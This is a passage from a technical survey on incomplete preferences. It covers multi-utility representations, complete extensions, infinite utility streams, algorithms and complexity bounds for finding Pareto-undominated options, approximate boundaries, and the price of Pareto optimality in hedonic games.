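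Gorno and Monteiro offer an equivalent condition that is closer to the classical one for complete preorders. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a complete preorder has a numerical representation exactly when some countable set Z contains, for every x ≻ y, an option z with x ≿ z ≿ y. For incomplete preorders, Gorno and Monteiro replace the single options in Z with strata, which are disjoint sets of options. No stratum contains a strictly ranked pair, and no two strata conflict in how their members rank against each other. A stratum separates x ≻ y if x is at least as good as some member and y is not strictly preferred to any member.

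For the Pareto order on the plane, the lines on which the two payoffs add up to a rational number are suitable strata. If x ≻ y, some rational number q lies between their payoff sums. Lowering the payoffs of x until they add up to q gives a point on the line for q, so x is at least as good as some point on that line. Every point on the line has a higher sum than y, so y cannot be strictly preferred to any of them.

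Gorno and Monteiro give a partial order that has a strictly increasing function but does not have countably many separating strata within the original set. Their condition therefore allows hypothetical options to be added. Given a strictly increasing function u, they add a "shadow" of each option x at every rational level below u(x). Shadows of different options at the same level are incomparable, so each level forms a stratum. There are only countably many rational levels, so countably many strata suffice, however large the original set is. They call a preorder separable if it fits inside one with countably many separating strata, and they prove that separable preorders are exactly those with strictly increasing functions.

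### Keeping the gaps with several scores

A strictly increasing function does not determine the preorder it came from. Two options with the same score may be indifferent or incomparable, and an option with a higher score may be strictly preferred to the other or incomparable to it. In the running example, the sum of payoffs turns the seven incomparable pairs into six strict rankings and one tie, between a and c. It also ties b and b′. The scores don't distinguish these two ties, although b and b′ have identical payoffs and a and c differ as much as any two strategies in the set.

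A multi-utility representation keeps these distinctions because at least two of its scores rank incomparable options in opposite orders, while indifferent options tie on every score. But maximising only one of the scores may lead to a dominated option. In the running example, the two payoffs form a multi-utility representation, but payoff 2 gives a and e the same score even though a ≻ e. If the menu contained only a and e, maximising payoff 2 would allow either.

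A Richter–Peleg multi-utility avoids this problem by using only strictly increasing functions. In the running example, we can add to each payoff a tenth of the other. The scores are then (6.1, 1.6) for a, (3.3, 3.3) for b and b′, (1.6, 6.1) for c, (2.2, 2.2) for d and (1.1, 1.1) for e. These pairs produce the same preorder, and a strictly preferred option always scores higher on both functions.

Such a family exists exactly when at least one strictly increasing function does. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) reports this result, which is due to Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon. If the family exists, any member is a strictly increasing function. For the converse, let f be strictly increasing and take any multi-utility representation. Replace each member v with the functions v + f/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Each is strictly increasing.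 If x scores at least as high as y on all of them, letting n grow shows that v(x) ≥ v(y) for every v, so x ≿ y.

This construction turns a finite family of functions into an infinite one, which is sometimes unavoidable. Bosi and colleagues show that if a finite family of upper semicontinuous, strictly increasing functions represents a preorder, then for each option, the set of strictly worse options is open. The Pareto order on the unit square lacks this property, so no such finite family can represent it, although its two payoffs form an ordinary multi-utility representation.

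Bosi and colleagues also look for finite families of functions whose maximisers together make up the whole boundary. They assume that every set of mutually incomparable options is finite. The boundary then contains only finitely many indifference classes, because boundary options from different classes are incomparable. The assumption excludes many ordinary problems, such as those where the boundary is the sloping side of a triangle.

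The size of the family also matters for finding a single score. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) shows that if a countable family represents a preorder, some strictly increasing function gives equal scores only to indifferent options. The converse is false, since some preorders have such a function but no countable multi-utility representation. In the running example, the sum of payoffs plus a tenth of payoff 1 is such a function, giving 7.6 to a and 7.1 to c. This removes the false tie between a and c but creates another false strict ranking, with a above c.

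*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) examines how to recover all the undominated lotteries. In the standard representation, due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, one lottery ranks at least as high as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in a family of utility functions. Maximising the expected value of one of these functions can select a dominated lottery if the function gives two lotteries the same expected utility even though one is strictly preferred. If the family is not compact, some undominated lotteries may not maximise the expected value of any function in it.

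Evren avoids both problems with a compact, convex family of functions, each of which has a higher expectation for a strictly better lottery. In a convex set of lotteries, the undominated ones are exactly those that maximise the expectation of some function in the family. This requires a different form of continuity, in which the lotteries strictly better than any given lottery form an open set, as do those strictly worse. If the menu is not convex, the method leaves out options like b, which are worse than a mixture of other options.

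### Complete extensions

A chooser can also rank the pairs that the preorder leaves unranked, instead of assigning numbers. An extension of a preorder keeps all its weak and strict rankings and adds others, and a complete extension ranks every pair. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has a complete extension. Treating each group of indifferent options as a single option carries the result over to preorders.

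In a finite set, we can build a complete extension by ranking one incomparable pair at a time. Suppose x and y are incomparable and we decide to rank x above y. By transitivity, we must then rank p above q whenever p ≿ x and y ≿ q. This cannot contradict an existing ranking, because if q ≿ p already held, then y ≿ q ≿ p ≿ x would make x and y comparable. After finitely many steps, no incomparable pairs remain.

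In an infinite set this process may never end, so the usual proof applies Zorn's lemma to the collection of all extensions. If extensions form a chain, each adding rankings to the last, combining their rankings gives another extension. The lemma therefore gives an extension that we cannot enlarge. It must be complete, because otherwise we could fill another gap. Proving Szpilrajn's theorem takes less than the full axiom of choice, but we cannot prove it in standard set theory without that axiom.

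The running example has 12 complete extensions that add no ties. Strategies b and b′ come first in six of them, a in three and c in three. Strategies d and e never come first.

In general, an option is undominated exactly when it is a greatest option under some complete extension. An extension keeps every strict preference, so its greatest options are undominated in the original preorder. Conversely, if x is undominated, we can rank x and everything indifferent to it above all other options without reversing any strict preference, then use Szpilrajn's theorem to complete the ranking. Unlike White's theorem, this result does not require a strictly increasing function.

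A complete extension of a preorder may have no numerical representation, even when the original preorder has a strictly increasing function. On the unit square, for example, the sum of payoffs is strictly increasing for the Pareto order. The lexicographic order extends the Pareto order by always giving priority to the first payoff, but no numerical score can reproduce the resulting ranking.

### Infinite utility streams

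Economists and philosophers meet a more serious version of this problem when they compare policies that affect an endless sequence of generations. A utility stream lists the utility of generation 1, generation 2 and so on without end. Two requirements seem modest:

- **Strong Pareto:** If one stream is at least as high as another for every generation and higher for at least one, it is strictly better.
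- **Finite anonymity:** Rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.

With finitely many generations, total utility satisfies both strong Pareto and equal treatment of generations. With infinitely many, the obvious scores fail one or the other. Weighting generation n by 1/2ⁿ satisfies strong Pareto, but one unit of utility then adds ½ to the score if it goes to the first generation and only ¼ if it goes to the second. Long-run average utility treats generations equally, but it doesn't rise when only one generation gains.

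Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued score satisfies both requirements. The proof needs only utilities of 0 and 1. Suppose W were such a score, and list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, ….

1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives generation n a utility of 1 if qₙ < r and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(r)) > W(x(r)).
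2. If s > r, infinitely many generations have 1 in x(s) and 0 in x(r). If the generation raised in y(r) is not one of them, exchange its utility with that of a generation that is. By anonymity, this leaves the score unchanged. The stream x(s) is now at least as high for every generation and higher for infinitely many, so W(x(s)) > W(y(r)).
3. The intervals from W(x(r)) to W(y(r)) therefore do not overlap. There is one for every real number r, which is impossible for the same reason as in the lexicographic order.

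Gorno and Monteiro connect this result to the general theory through the Suppes–Sen preorder. Under this preorder, one stream is at least as good as another if rearranging finitely many of the first stream's utilities can give every generation at least as much utility as the second stream does. A score satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity exactly when it is strictly increasing under this preorder, so the impossibility theorem means that the preorder is not separable.

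Svensson proved in 1980, using Szpilrajn's theorem, that complete rankings satisfying both requirements exist. His proof does not produce a ranking that anyone could use, and later results show that no other proof can. According to *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), William Zame showed that any such ranking implies the existence of a set that is not Lebesgue measurable, meaning that the standard theory of length cannot assign it a size. Luc Lauwers showed that such a ranking implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set, even if the efficiency requirement applies only to improvements for infinitely many generations.

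A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. We can build one from a complete ranking of streams that satisfies strong Pareto. An infinite set N of generations n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … divides the generations from n₁ onward into blocks, where the first block runs from n₁ to just before n₂, the second from n₂ to just before n₃, and so on. The stream x gives 1 to generations in odd-numbered blocks and 0 to everyone else, and the stream y does the same for even-numbered blocks. N belongs to the collection if x is strictly better than y.

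1. Suppose N is not in the collection. Completeness then makes y at least as good as x. Remove n₁ from N. The new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x without its first block, which is strictly worse than the old x. The new x is therefore strictly better than the new y, so this subset is in the collection.
2. Suppose N is in the collection. Remove n₁ again, and also remove n₄, n₅ and so on up to some n₂ₖ₋₁. The new x is the old y without some of its even-numbered blocks. The new y is the old x without its first block but with those even-numbered blocks added. If k is large enough, the added blocks contain at least as many generations as the lost one, so by anonymity and strong Pareto the new y is at least as good as the old x. It is then strictly better than the new x, so this subset is not in the collection.

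Every infinite set therefore has infinite subsets of both kinds. Set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that a non-Ramsey set exists, so it cannot prove that a complete ranking of this kind does either. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* adds that the converses of Zame's and Lauwers's results fail, so a complete ranking with these properties needs more of the axiom of choice than either kind of irregular set does.

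Weakening the efficiency requirement does not easily avoid these results. Under weak Pareto, a stream must be ranked strictly better only if every generation gains. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) reports that weak Pareto and anonymity together still imply a non-measurable set when utilities range from 0 to 1, and a non-Ramsey set when they can be any whole numbers, including negative ones. In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) find that rankings have neither a numerical representation nor an explicit description if they satisfy anonymity and count improvements for a non-negligible share of generations, measured by upper asymptotic density, as strictly better.

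A planner can avoid both obstacles by comparing only a countable list of policies. The Suppes–Sen preorder has an explicit definition, and on a countable set the method of adding 1/2ⁿ for each listed policy gives a score that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. But the score depends on the order of the list, and reordering it can reverse the ranking of two policies that the Suppes–Sen preorder leaves incomparable.

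## Computing the undominated set

Every finite set has undominated options, but finding them can take a lot of work. The amount depends on how the options are presented. We may have an expert who can only compare two options at a time, a table that lists every option's payoffs, or a structure that defines the options without listing them, such as a road network and its possible routes.

### Asking about pairs

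Suppose we can learn about a preorder only by asking how two options compare, and each answer names one of the four possible relations. Among n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in the worst case we must ask about all of them. If every answer so far has been "incomparable" and one pair remains, either option in that pair could still be strictly preferred to the other without breaking transitivity.

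Comparing two options can be expensive. A biologist, for example, may have to run an experiment to learn which of two strains of bacteria is fitter. *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) shows that far fewer comparisons are enough if at most w options can be mutually incomparable. Its method goes through the options one at a time and keeps a list of candidates.

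1. Compare the new option with the candidates in turn.
2. If a candidate is strictly preferred to the new option, discard the new option.
3. Otherwise, remove every candidate to which the new option is strictly preferred, and add the new option to the list.

The candidates are always incomparable with one another, so there are never more than w of them, and the method needs at most wn questions. Daskalakis and colleagues assume no ties, but the method also works with ties. If the new option ties with a candidate, we can store the two together and ask nothing more about the new one. For the six strategies of the running example, taken in the order a, b, b′, c, d, e, we need 8 questions instead of 15.

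No method can guarantee much less. Whoever answers the questions could divide the options into w chains, with no rankings between chains, and give each option a quota of w − 1 "incomparable" answers before revealing any rankings for it. Each of these answers counts towards the quotas of two options, so using up the quotas takes at least (w − 1)n/2 questions. Finding the top of every chain takes another n − w, for a total of at least (w + 1)n/2 − w. When w equals n, the total is again n(n − 1)/2.

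For 1,000 options with w = 10, the method compares at most 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs. No method can guarantee fewer than 5,490 comparisons. A version that takes the options and candidates in random order needs at most about 5,710 on average.

### Sorting by payoff

If we know the payoffs, we can sort the options before comparing them. With two payoffs, one pass through the sorted list is enough.

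1. Sort the options by first payoff, highest first, and break ties by the second payoff.
2. Go down the list and keep track of the highest second payoff so far. Keep an option if it beats that record, or if its payoffs are identical to those of the last option kept.

| Strategy | Payoffs | Record before this strategy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (6, 1) | none | keep |
| b | (3, 3) | 1 | keep |
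| b′ | (3, 3) | 3 | keep, identical to b |
| d | (2, 2) | 3 | discard |
| c | (1, 6) | 3 | keep |
| e | (1, 1) | 6 | discard |

If step 2 kept only strategies that beat the record, it would lose b′, although nothing is strictly preferred to b′. If it kept every strategy that matches the record, it would keep e on the menu {a, e}, even though e ties with a on the second payoff and is worse on the first. The order within ties also matters, because on the menu {c, e} a program that reached e first would keep it.

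Sorting takes about n log n steps and the pass takes n. For three payoffs, Emmerich and Deutz describe a similar pass that replaces the single record with a balanced search tree. The tree holds the second and third payoffs of the options undominated on those two payoffs so far. Each option enters and leaves the tree at most once, taking about log n steps each time, so the total is still about n log n.

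### Divide and conquer

In 1975, H. T. Kung, Fabrizio Luccio and Franco Preparata published a method for finding the undominated options with any number of payoffs. Grouping identical options first keeps them from eliminating each other.

1. Sort the options by first payoff, breaking ties by the later payoffs, and split the list into a top half and a bottom half. Nothing in the bottom half can be strictly preferred to anything in the top half.
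2. Use the same method to find the undominated options within each half.
3. Remove any survivor from the bottom half that is dominated by a survivor from the top half.

In the running example, the top half is {a, b, b′}, and all three survive. The bottom half is {d, c, e}, of which d and c survive. Step 3 can ignore the first payoff, because every option in the top half has a first payoff at least as high as any in the bottom half. The highest second payoff in the top half is 3, which eliminates d but not c.

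With more payoffs, step 3 also splits both groups of survivors at the median of the second payoff. A top-half option with a low second payoff cannot dominate a bottom-half option with a high one. When the top-half option has the high second payoff and the bottom-half option has the low one, we can ignore that payoff as well and compare the rest. The remaining comparisons, high with high and low with low, are smaller versions of the same problem.

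For d > 3 payoffs, the method takes about n(log n)^(d−2) steps, according to *Multivariate analysis for Maxima in High Dimensions* (2017), so each payoff beyond the third multiplies the time by about log n. Kung, Luccio and Preparata also proved that about n log n comparisons are necessary in the worst case. In 2011 Timothy Chan, Kasper Green Larsen and Mihai Pătraşcu found a randomised algorithm that takes about n log n steps on average for four payoffs and is faster than the earlier method by a factor of about log n for five or more.

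The search can be faster when the boundary is small. David Kirkpatrick and Raimund Seidel showed in 1985 how to find h undominated options in about n log h steps when there are two or three payoffs. With two payoffs, we again split the options into a top half and a bottom half, then find the top-half option m with the highest second payoff, breaking ties by the higher first payoff. Anything strictly preferred to m would also be in the top half, so m is undominated. We then discard everything that m dominates. The remaining top-half options have lower second payoffs than m, and the remaining bottom-half options have higher ones, so we can search the two groups separately. Each search finds a new undominated option, so the running time depends on h.

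*Multivariate analysis for Maxima in High Dimensions* extends Peyman Afshani and colleagues' finer bound, which also depends on how the points are arranged. None of this helps much when nearly every option is undominated, which often happens by chance when there are many payoffs.

### Many payoffs and the orthogonal vectors conjecture

The factor (log n)^(d−2) grows quickly with the number of payoffs, d. For a million options, log n is about 20 in base 2, so with eight payoffs the factor is about 64 million. Ignoring constants, it would then be quicker to compare every pair, which takes about n²d steps. Some evidence suggests that no algorithm does much better than this once d is a large enough multiple of log n.

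The evidence comes from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n strings each, all made of 0s and 1s, the problem is to decide whether some string a from the first list and some string b from the second never have a 1 in the same place. The orthogonal vectors conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for strings of length c log n.

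An algorithm for finding boundaries would also solve this problem. We swap the 0s and 1s in each b to get b*. Then a and b share no 1 exactly when b* is at least as high as a in every place. We make each a and each b* an option, with its digits as payoffs, and add two more payoffs. The i-th string in the first list gets i and n − i, and every b* gets n + 1 on both. With these extra payoffs, no a can dominate another, but b* dominates a whenever its digits are all at least as high as a's. An orthogonal pair therefore exists exactly when some a is off the boundary. If we could find the boundary in n^(2−ε) steps when the number of payoffs is any constant multiple of log n, the conjecture would be false.

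The conjecture is still open, according to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), but it has lost its main support, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis says that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true takes almost 2ⁿ steps when its clauses are long enough. Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that the hypothesis implies the conjecture. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how, in October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic found algorithms that refute the hypothesis. The implication runs only from the hypothesis to the conjecture, so the new algorithms do not solve the orthogonal vectors problem any faster.

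A second source of support, concerning longer strings, rested on the Hyperclique Hypothesis. Fischer (2026) refuted the hypothesis a month later in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*.

Chukhin provides some evidence without assuming any hypothesis, by showing that constant-depth circuits, which compute with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve the problem when the strings are somewhat longer, with length a power of log n. These circuits are much weaker than an ordinary computer. Researchers still rely on the conjecture, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) assumes a version for randomised algorithms. But several similar hypotheses were refuted within weeks of one another, so it would be rash to treat the quadratic barrier as permanent.

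With n options and n payoffs, comparing every pair of options takes about n³ steps, but a faster method exists. In 1991, Jiří Matoušek showed how to count, for all pairs at once, the payoffs on which one option is at least as high as the other. The method sorts the options on each payoff and divides each ordering into blocks. It uses fast matrix multiplication to count pairs in different blocks and compares pairs in the same block directly. This takes about n^((3+ω)/2) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Fischer gives 9/4 as the current upper bound on ω, which makes the total about n^2.625.

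### Lower bounds that fell in 2026

Sometimes a chooser makes two separate decisions whose payoffs add up, such as picking a train to the coast and a ferry from there. If n trains and n ferries are undominated, they form n² combinations, and the undominated combinations are called the Pareto sum of the two sets. Researchers had reason to think that finding the Pareto sum takes about n² steps, even when it contains only about n combinations.

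*Pareto Sums of Pareto Sets* (2024) based this on the (min,+)-convolution hypothesis. The convolution of two lists a and b has as its x-th entry the smallest value of a[i] + b[j] with i + j = x, and the hypothesis is that computing it takes about n² steps. To turn the lists into a Pareto sum in which lower numbers are better, we represent a[i] by the point (i, a[i] + (n − i)U), where U is very large, and do the same for b. Because U is so large, a sum with a higher first coordinate always has a lower second one, so sums with different x never dominate each other. For each x, the undominated sum is the one with the smallest a[i] + b[j], so we can read the convolution from the boundary. *Completeness Theorems for k-SUM and Geometric Friends* (2025) derived lower bounds for Pareto sums from the 3SUM hypothesis, which is that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n²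 steps.

Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The same algorithm refutes the convolution hypothesis and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis. The quadratic lower bounds for Pareto sums therefore no longer have support. This doesn't give a faster algorithm for Pareto sums, because the reductions turn convolution and 3SUM problems into Pareto sums, not the reverse.

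A faster method was already available for approximate answers. *Approximating Pareto Sum via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus Convolution* (Gokaj, 2026) shows that approximating a Pareto sum within a fixed additive error is as hard as an easier kind of convolution, which has subquadratic algorithms. A simplified version of one of these algorithms beat the quadratic methods on some large enough test problems.

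Another lower bound applies to sets that change over time, such as a list of flats for rent. *Tight Dynamic Problem Lower Bounds from Generalized BMM and OMv* (2022) shows that keeping count of the undominated points with three payoffs takes about √n steps per change or query if the online matrix-vector conjecture is true. The conjecture is that multiplying an n × n matrix of 0s and 1s by n vectors takes about n³ steps if each answer is due before the next vector arrives. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute some variants that give the algorithm advance hints, but not the conjecture itself, and *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection* (2026) still assumes it.

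### When the boundary is too long to list

A short description can define an enormous set of options. Suppose a journey has 30 stages, numbered from 0 to 29, and stage i offers two roads. One costs 2ⁱ cents and takes no time, and the other is free and takes 2ⁱ seconds. There are only 60 roads but 2³⁰ routes, more than a billion. Every route's cents and seconds add up to 2³⁰ − 1, so this is a constant-sum problem and no route is strictly preferred to another. No two routes have the same cost, since each cost is a different sum of powers of 2. The boundary therefore contains a different trade-off for every route, and no algorithm can list them all quickly.

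Finding the routes one at a time can also be hard. A standard shortest-path algorithm can minimise a weighted sum of cost and time, but in this example all the routes tie if the weights are equal, and otherwise the algorithm returns either the route that costs nothing or the route that takes no time. Deciding whether any route stays within given limits on both cost and time is NP-complete, because with other costs and times on the roads it can become the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals.

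### Approximate boundaries

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2000 that a short list of options can approximate even a boundary of this size. For every option, the list, called an ε-approximate boundary, contains one that is at least as good or within a factor of 1 + ε on every payoff. If the payoffs are costs and ε is 0.1, then for any option, some option on the list is at most 10% higher on each cost.

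The proof lays a grid over the possible payoffs. Suppose every payoff lies between 1 and M. Cut this range at 1, 1 + ε, (1 + ε)² and so on, which gives about log M/log(1 + ε) intervals. With d payoffs, the intervals divide the options into cells, and two options in the same cell differ by less than a factor of 1 + ε on each payoff. One option from each occupied cell is therefore enough. We can save a dimension by grouping the options by their intervals on the first d − 1 payoffs and keeping the option that is best on the last payoff in each group. The list then has at most about

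(log M/log(1 + ε))^(d−1)

members.

In the 30-stage example, adding one cent and one second to every route makes both totals run from 1 to 2³⁰. The range of costs can then be divided into 219 intervals, with the costs in each differing by at most 10%. Keeping the fastest route in each interval gives a list of at most 219 routes. For each of the billion routes, some route on the list takes no longer and costs at most 10% more.

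The grid shows that a short list exists, but we still have to find it without checking every option. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that, for a fixed number of payoffs, an approximate boundary can be found in polynomial time if and only if the following problem can be solved in polynomial time: given a target for each payoff, either find an option that meets all the targets or establish that no option beats every target by a factor of 1 + ε.

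For routes, rounding makes this possible. If T is the target time and k is the largest number of roads in a route, we round each road's time down to a multiple of εT/k. Measured in units of εT/k, times up to T are then whole numbers no larger than k/ε, so we can store the cheapest way to reach each junction in each of these times. Rounding lowers each road's time by at most εT/k, and so the whole route's time by at most εT.

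The method requires the number of payoffs, d, to be fixed, because the list can grow exponentially with d. The payoffs must also have meaningful ratios, since "within 10%" is undefined for a preorder without numbers. Options on the list may be dominated, sometimes by far better ones, but we can safely delete any that another listed option dominates.

### Short lists with bounded regret

A hotel comparison website may have room for only ten hotels, whatever ε that implies. In 2010, Danupon Nanongkai and colleagues proposed choosing the list by its regret, the share of a user's best possible score lost by choosing from the list instead of the whole set. They assumed that each user scores hotels by a weighted sum with non-negative weights, which the site does not know.

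With two payoffs, a list of k options can keep every such user's regret to at most 1/k, however many options there are in total.

1. Scale both payoffs so that they run from 0 to 1. Put the option with the highest first payoff on the list.
2. Divide the range of the first payoff into k − 1 equal intervals, and from each one add the option with the highest second payoff.
3. Take a user whose best score is s and whose weight on the first payoff is w. The listed option from the same interval as the user's favourite has at least as high a second payoff and falls short on the first by at most 1/(k − 1). The user therefore loses at most w/(k − 1).
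4. The option from step 1 scores at least w, so the user also loses at most s − w. The smaller of the two losses is greatest when w is (k − 1)s/k, and it is then s/k.

Ten hotels are therefore enough to give every user at least 90% of their best score. A similar construction works with more payoffs, but it needs longer lists for the same guarantee. Finding the best list of a given length is NP-hard with three or more payoffs.

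The guarantee covers only weighted sums. In the running example, the list {a, c} has no regret because b never has the highest weighted sum. But a user who scores each strategy by its smaller payoff would get 3 from b and only 1 from a or c. A 10% approximate boundary would protect this user because it must include b or b′.

### Optimising over the boundary

Sometimes an outsider has a goal but will accept only efficient options. For example, a school authority might want to keep travel costs low while using only assignments of places in which no pupil could be made better off without making another worse off. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (van Rossum and Dollevoet, 2025) studies this problem when the outsider's goal and everyone's payoffs are linear and the available options are defined by linear inequalities.

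Without the efficiency requirement, this would be an ordinary linear programme. The requirement makes it hard because the boundary need not be convex, so a local search can stop before it reaches the cheapest efficient point. Suppose the available payoffs form the polygon with corners (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3) and (5, 0), and the outsider pays the sum of the payoffs. The cheapest point is (0, 0), but it is inefficient. The efficient boundary runs from (0, 4) through (3, 3) to (5, 0), and the costs at these corners are 4, 6 and 5. Every efficient point near (5, 0) costs more than 5, so a local search that starts there stops immediately, even though (0, 4) costs only 4.

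Some parts of the problem are easy. One linear programme can check whether a given option is efficient, and some corner of the feasible region is always an optimal solution. If the outsider's goal is itself a positively weighted sum of the payoffs, requiring the option to be efficient does not change the best achievable value. But in general, deciding whether any efficient option reaches a given value of the goal is NP-complete.

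To prove this, van Rossum and Dollevoet start from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether some efficient assignment of objects to people uses every object on a given list. A linear programme also allows mixtures of assignments. A mixture can dominate an option that no single option dominates, as an equal mixture of a and c dominates b, but they prove that this never happens with assignments.

The reason is simplest when nobody is indifferent between objects. In an efficient assignment, somebody has their favourite object, because otherwise someone could take an unused favourite or a group could trade in a circle. Any mixture that is at least as good for that person must always give them that object. We can then set the person and object aside and repeat the argument with the rest.

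Every efficient option here maximises some positively weighted sum of the payoffs, so a solver can search for the option and the weights together. The problem is bilinear because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown payoffs, but van Rossum and Dollevoet reduce the bilinear part to a single constraint. They also construct, for every n, a case with n people and n objects in which the first person's weight must be at least (n − 1)^(n−1) times the last person's, which is about 387 million times for ten people. Such large weights cause rounding errors, so they capped the weights in their experiments, which excludes part of the boundary.

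They tested their general method on 20 random assignment problems with 10 to 100 people, and compared it with an integer programme that Biró and Gudmundsson designed for such problems in 2021. Each run was limited to ten minutes. The integer programme proved its answer optimal on the five smallest problems and usually found an answer at least as good on the others. The general method did better on three problems with more objects than people. For 100 people and 1,000 objects, it reached a total welfare of 55,290, compared with 53,118 for the integer programme. For 10 people and 50 objects, the cap on the weights limited the general method to 224, below the optimum of 233, and for 100 people and 100 objects it found no solution in time. Neither method finished within ten minutes on any problem with 50 or more people.

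## What it costs to pick any undominated option

On Sen's view, a person who cannot find a best option may take any undominated one. This rule has three drawbacks. The option they take may be worth far less in total than another undominated option. A series of such choices can leave them with something worse than they started with. And if outcomes depend on chance, they may pass up a gamble that offers better results with the same probabilities.

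### The price of Pareto optimality

In the running example, every undominated strategy has a total payoff of 6 or 7. But options with payoffs (100, 1) and (0, 2) are also incomparable, and their totals are 101 and 2.

Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini (2016), in *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, measure this kind of loss by the price of Pareto optimality, which is the highest total payoff of any outcome divided by the lowest total of any efficient outcome. This ratio is 7/6, or about 1.17, in the running example and 50.5 for the pair (100, 1) and (0, 2). A ratio of 1 means that every efficient outcome has the highest possible total. If some efficient outcome has a total of zero or less, the ratio is infinite. The measure adapts the price of anarchy, which compares a game's best outcome with its worst equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues interpret it as the most that total welfare could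 suffer in a society that refuses any change that would harm one of its members.

Replacing 100 with larger numbers raises the price without limit, so any bound must come from the structure of the problem. Elkind and colleagues look for bounds in hedonic games, where people divide into groups and each person cares only about who is in their own group. Each person assigns a value to every other person, and being alone is worth 0. In the table, values are symmetric (two people value each other equally), and Δ is the largest number of people that anyone likes.

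| What a group is worth to a member | Values | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the other members' values | none negative | 1 |
| Sum of the other members' values | some negative | can be infinite |
| That sum divided by the group's size | positive or zero | no upper limit |
| That sum divided by the group's size | 1 (like) or 0 | at most 2Δ(Δ + 1) |
| That sum divided by the group's size | 1 or 0, and the links form a tree | at most Δ + 2 |
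| Average value of the other members | 1 or 0 | 1 |

When each person's payoff is the sum of the values they place on the others in their group, and no value is negative, merging two groups harms nobody. Every efficient outcome therefore puts people who value each other in the same group, which gives the highest total payoff. With negative values, an efficient outcome can have a negative total. Suppose person 1 values persons 2 and 3 at 1 each, and they each value person 1 at 1, but persons 2 and 3 value each other at −3. If all three form one group, person 1 gets 2 and the others get −2 each. The total is −2, but the outcome is efficient because any other grouping gives person 1 less.

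Dividing by the group's size can make an undominated option's total value much lower than the best possible total, even when nobody dislikes anybody. Put four people in a row, where neighbours value each other at 1, 200 and 1, and all other values are 0. If the first two pair up and the last two pair up, everyone gets ½, for a total of 2. This option is undominated because the people at the ends would get less in any other group. But if the middle two paired up, they would get 100 each, for a total of 200.

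If people only like each other or not, the price has a limit. The proof compares each efficient outcome with the best one.

1. An efficient outcome has no group larger than Δ(Δ + 1). In a larger group, everyone would get less than 1/(Δ + 1), because nobody likes more than Δ people. The group could split into smaller ones, each made up of one person and some of the people they like, and everyone would then get at least 1/(Δ + 1).
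2. Everyone who is not alone in the efficient outcome has someone they like in their group, so they get at least 1/(Δ(Δ + 1)).
3. In the best outcome, each of these people gets at most 1. The people who are alone in the efficient outcome do not like each other, or they would have paired up. Anything they get in the best outcome comes from links to the people who are not alone, and it adds less than 1 to the total for each of those people.
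4. The best total is therefore at most 2 for each person who is not alone, and the efficient total is at least 1/(Δ(Δ + 1)) for each. Dividing gives 2Δ(Δ + 1).

If nobody likes more than three people, the limit is 24, or 5 if the links form a tree.

For the last row of the table, Elkind and colleagues had shown only that the price lies between 1 and 2. *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020) proved that it is exactly 1. If values can be any size, the price again has no limit, but the paper also gives a method that always finds an efficient outcome with at least half the best total. The method pairs up the people who value each other most, then repeats this with whoever is left, so the loss depends heavily on how people arrive at an efficient outcome.

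A group might also require that nobody does worse than they would alone, which would rule out the grouping with a total of −2. This condition would not help the four people in a row, who all gain from their pairs. Bullinger also shows that finding an efficient outcome that meets the condition is NP-hard when people add up values or divide the sum by the group's size.

All these figures assume that payoffs can be added. If we measure the second payoff in units a hundredth of the size, (100, 1) and (0, 2) become (100, 100) and (0, 200). Both total 200, so the ratio of the best total to the worst undominated total falls from 50.5 to 1, although the Pareto order has not changed. A preorder without payoffs has no such ratio. A chooser who accepts the total as the right standard can rank every option by it, and so has no reason to pick an undominated option arbitrarily. The ratio matters more when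 no single chooser is in charge and the parties can agree only on efficiency.

### Swapping into a loss

Some losses can be identified without adding payoffs. Let A be strategy a, with payoffs (6, 1), let B be strategy b, with payoffs (3, 3), and let A⁻ be a slightly worse version of A, with payoffs (5, 1). A is strictly preferred to A⁻, and B is incomparable with both. A person who starts with A and considers each offer separately may swap A for B, and then B for A⁻. Neither swap gives them something worse than what they held just before it, but they end up with A⁻ when they could have kept A.

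The loss can be much larger. Under the Pareto order, for example, a person may swap (1000, 1) for (0, 2), and then (0, 2) for (1, 0).

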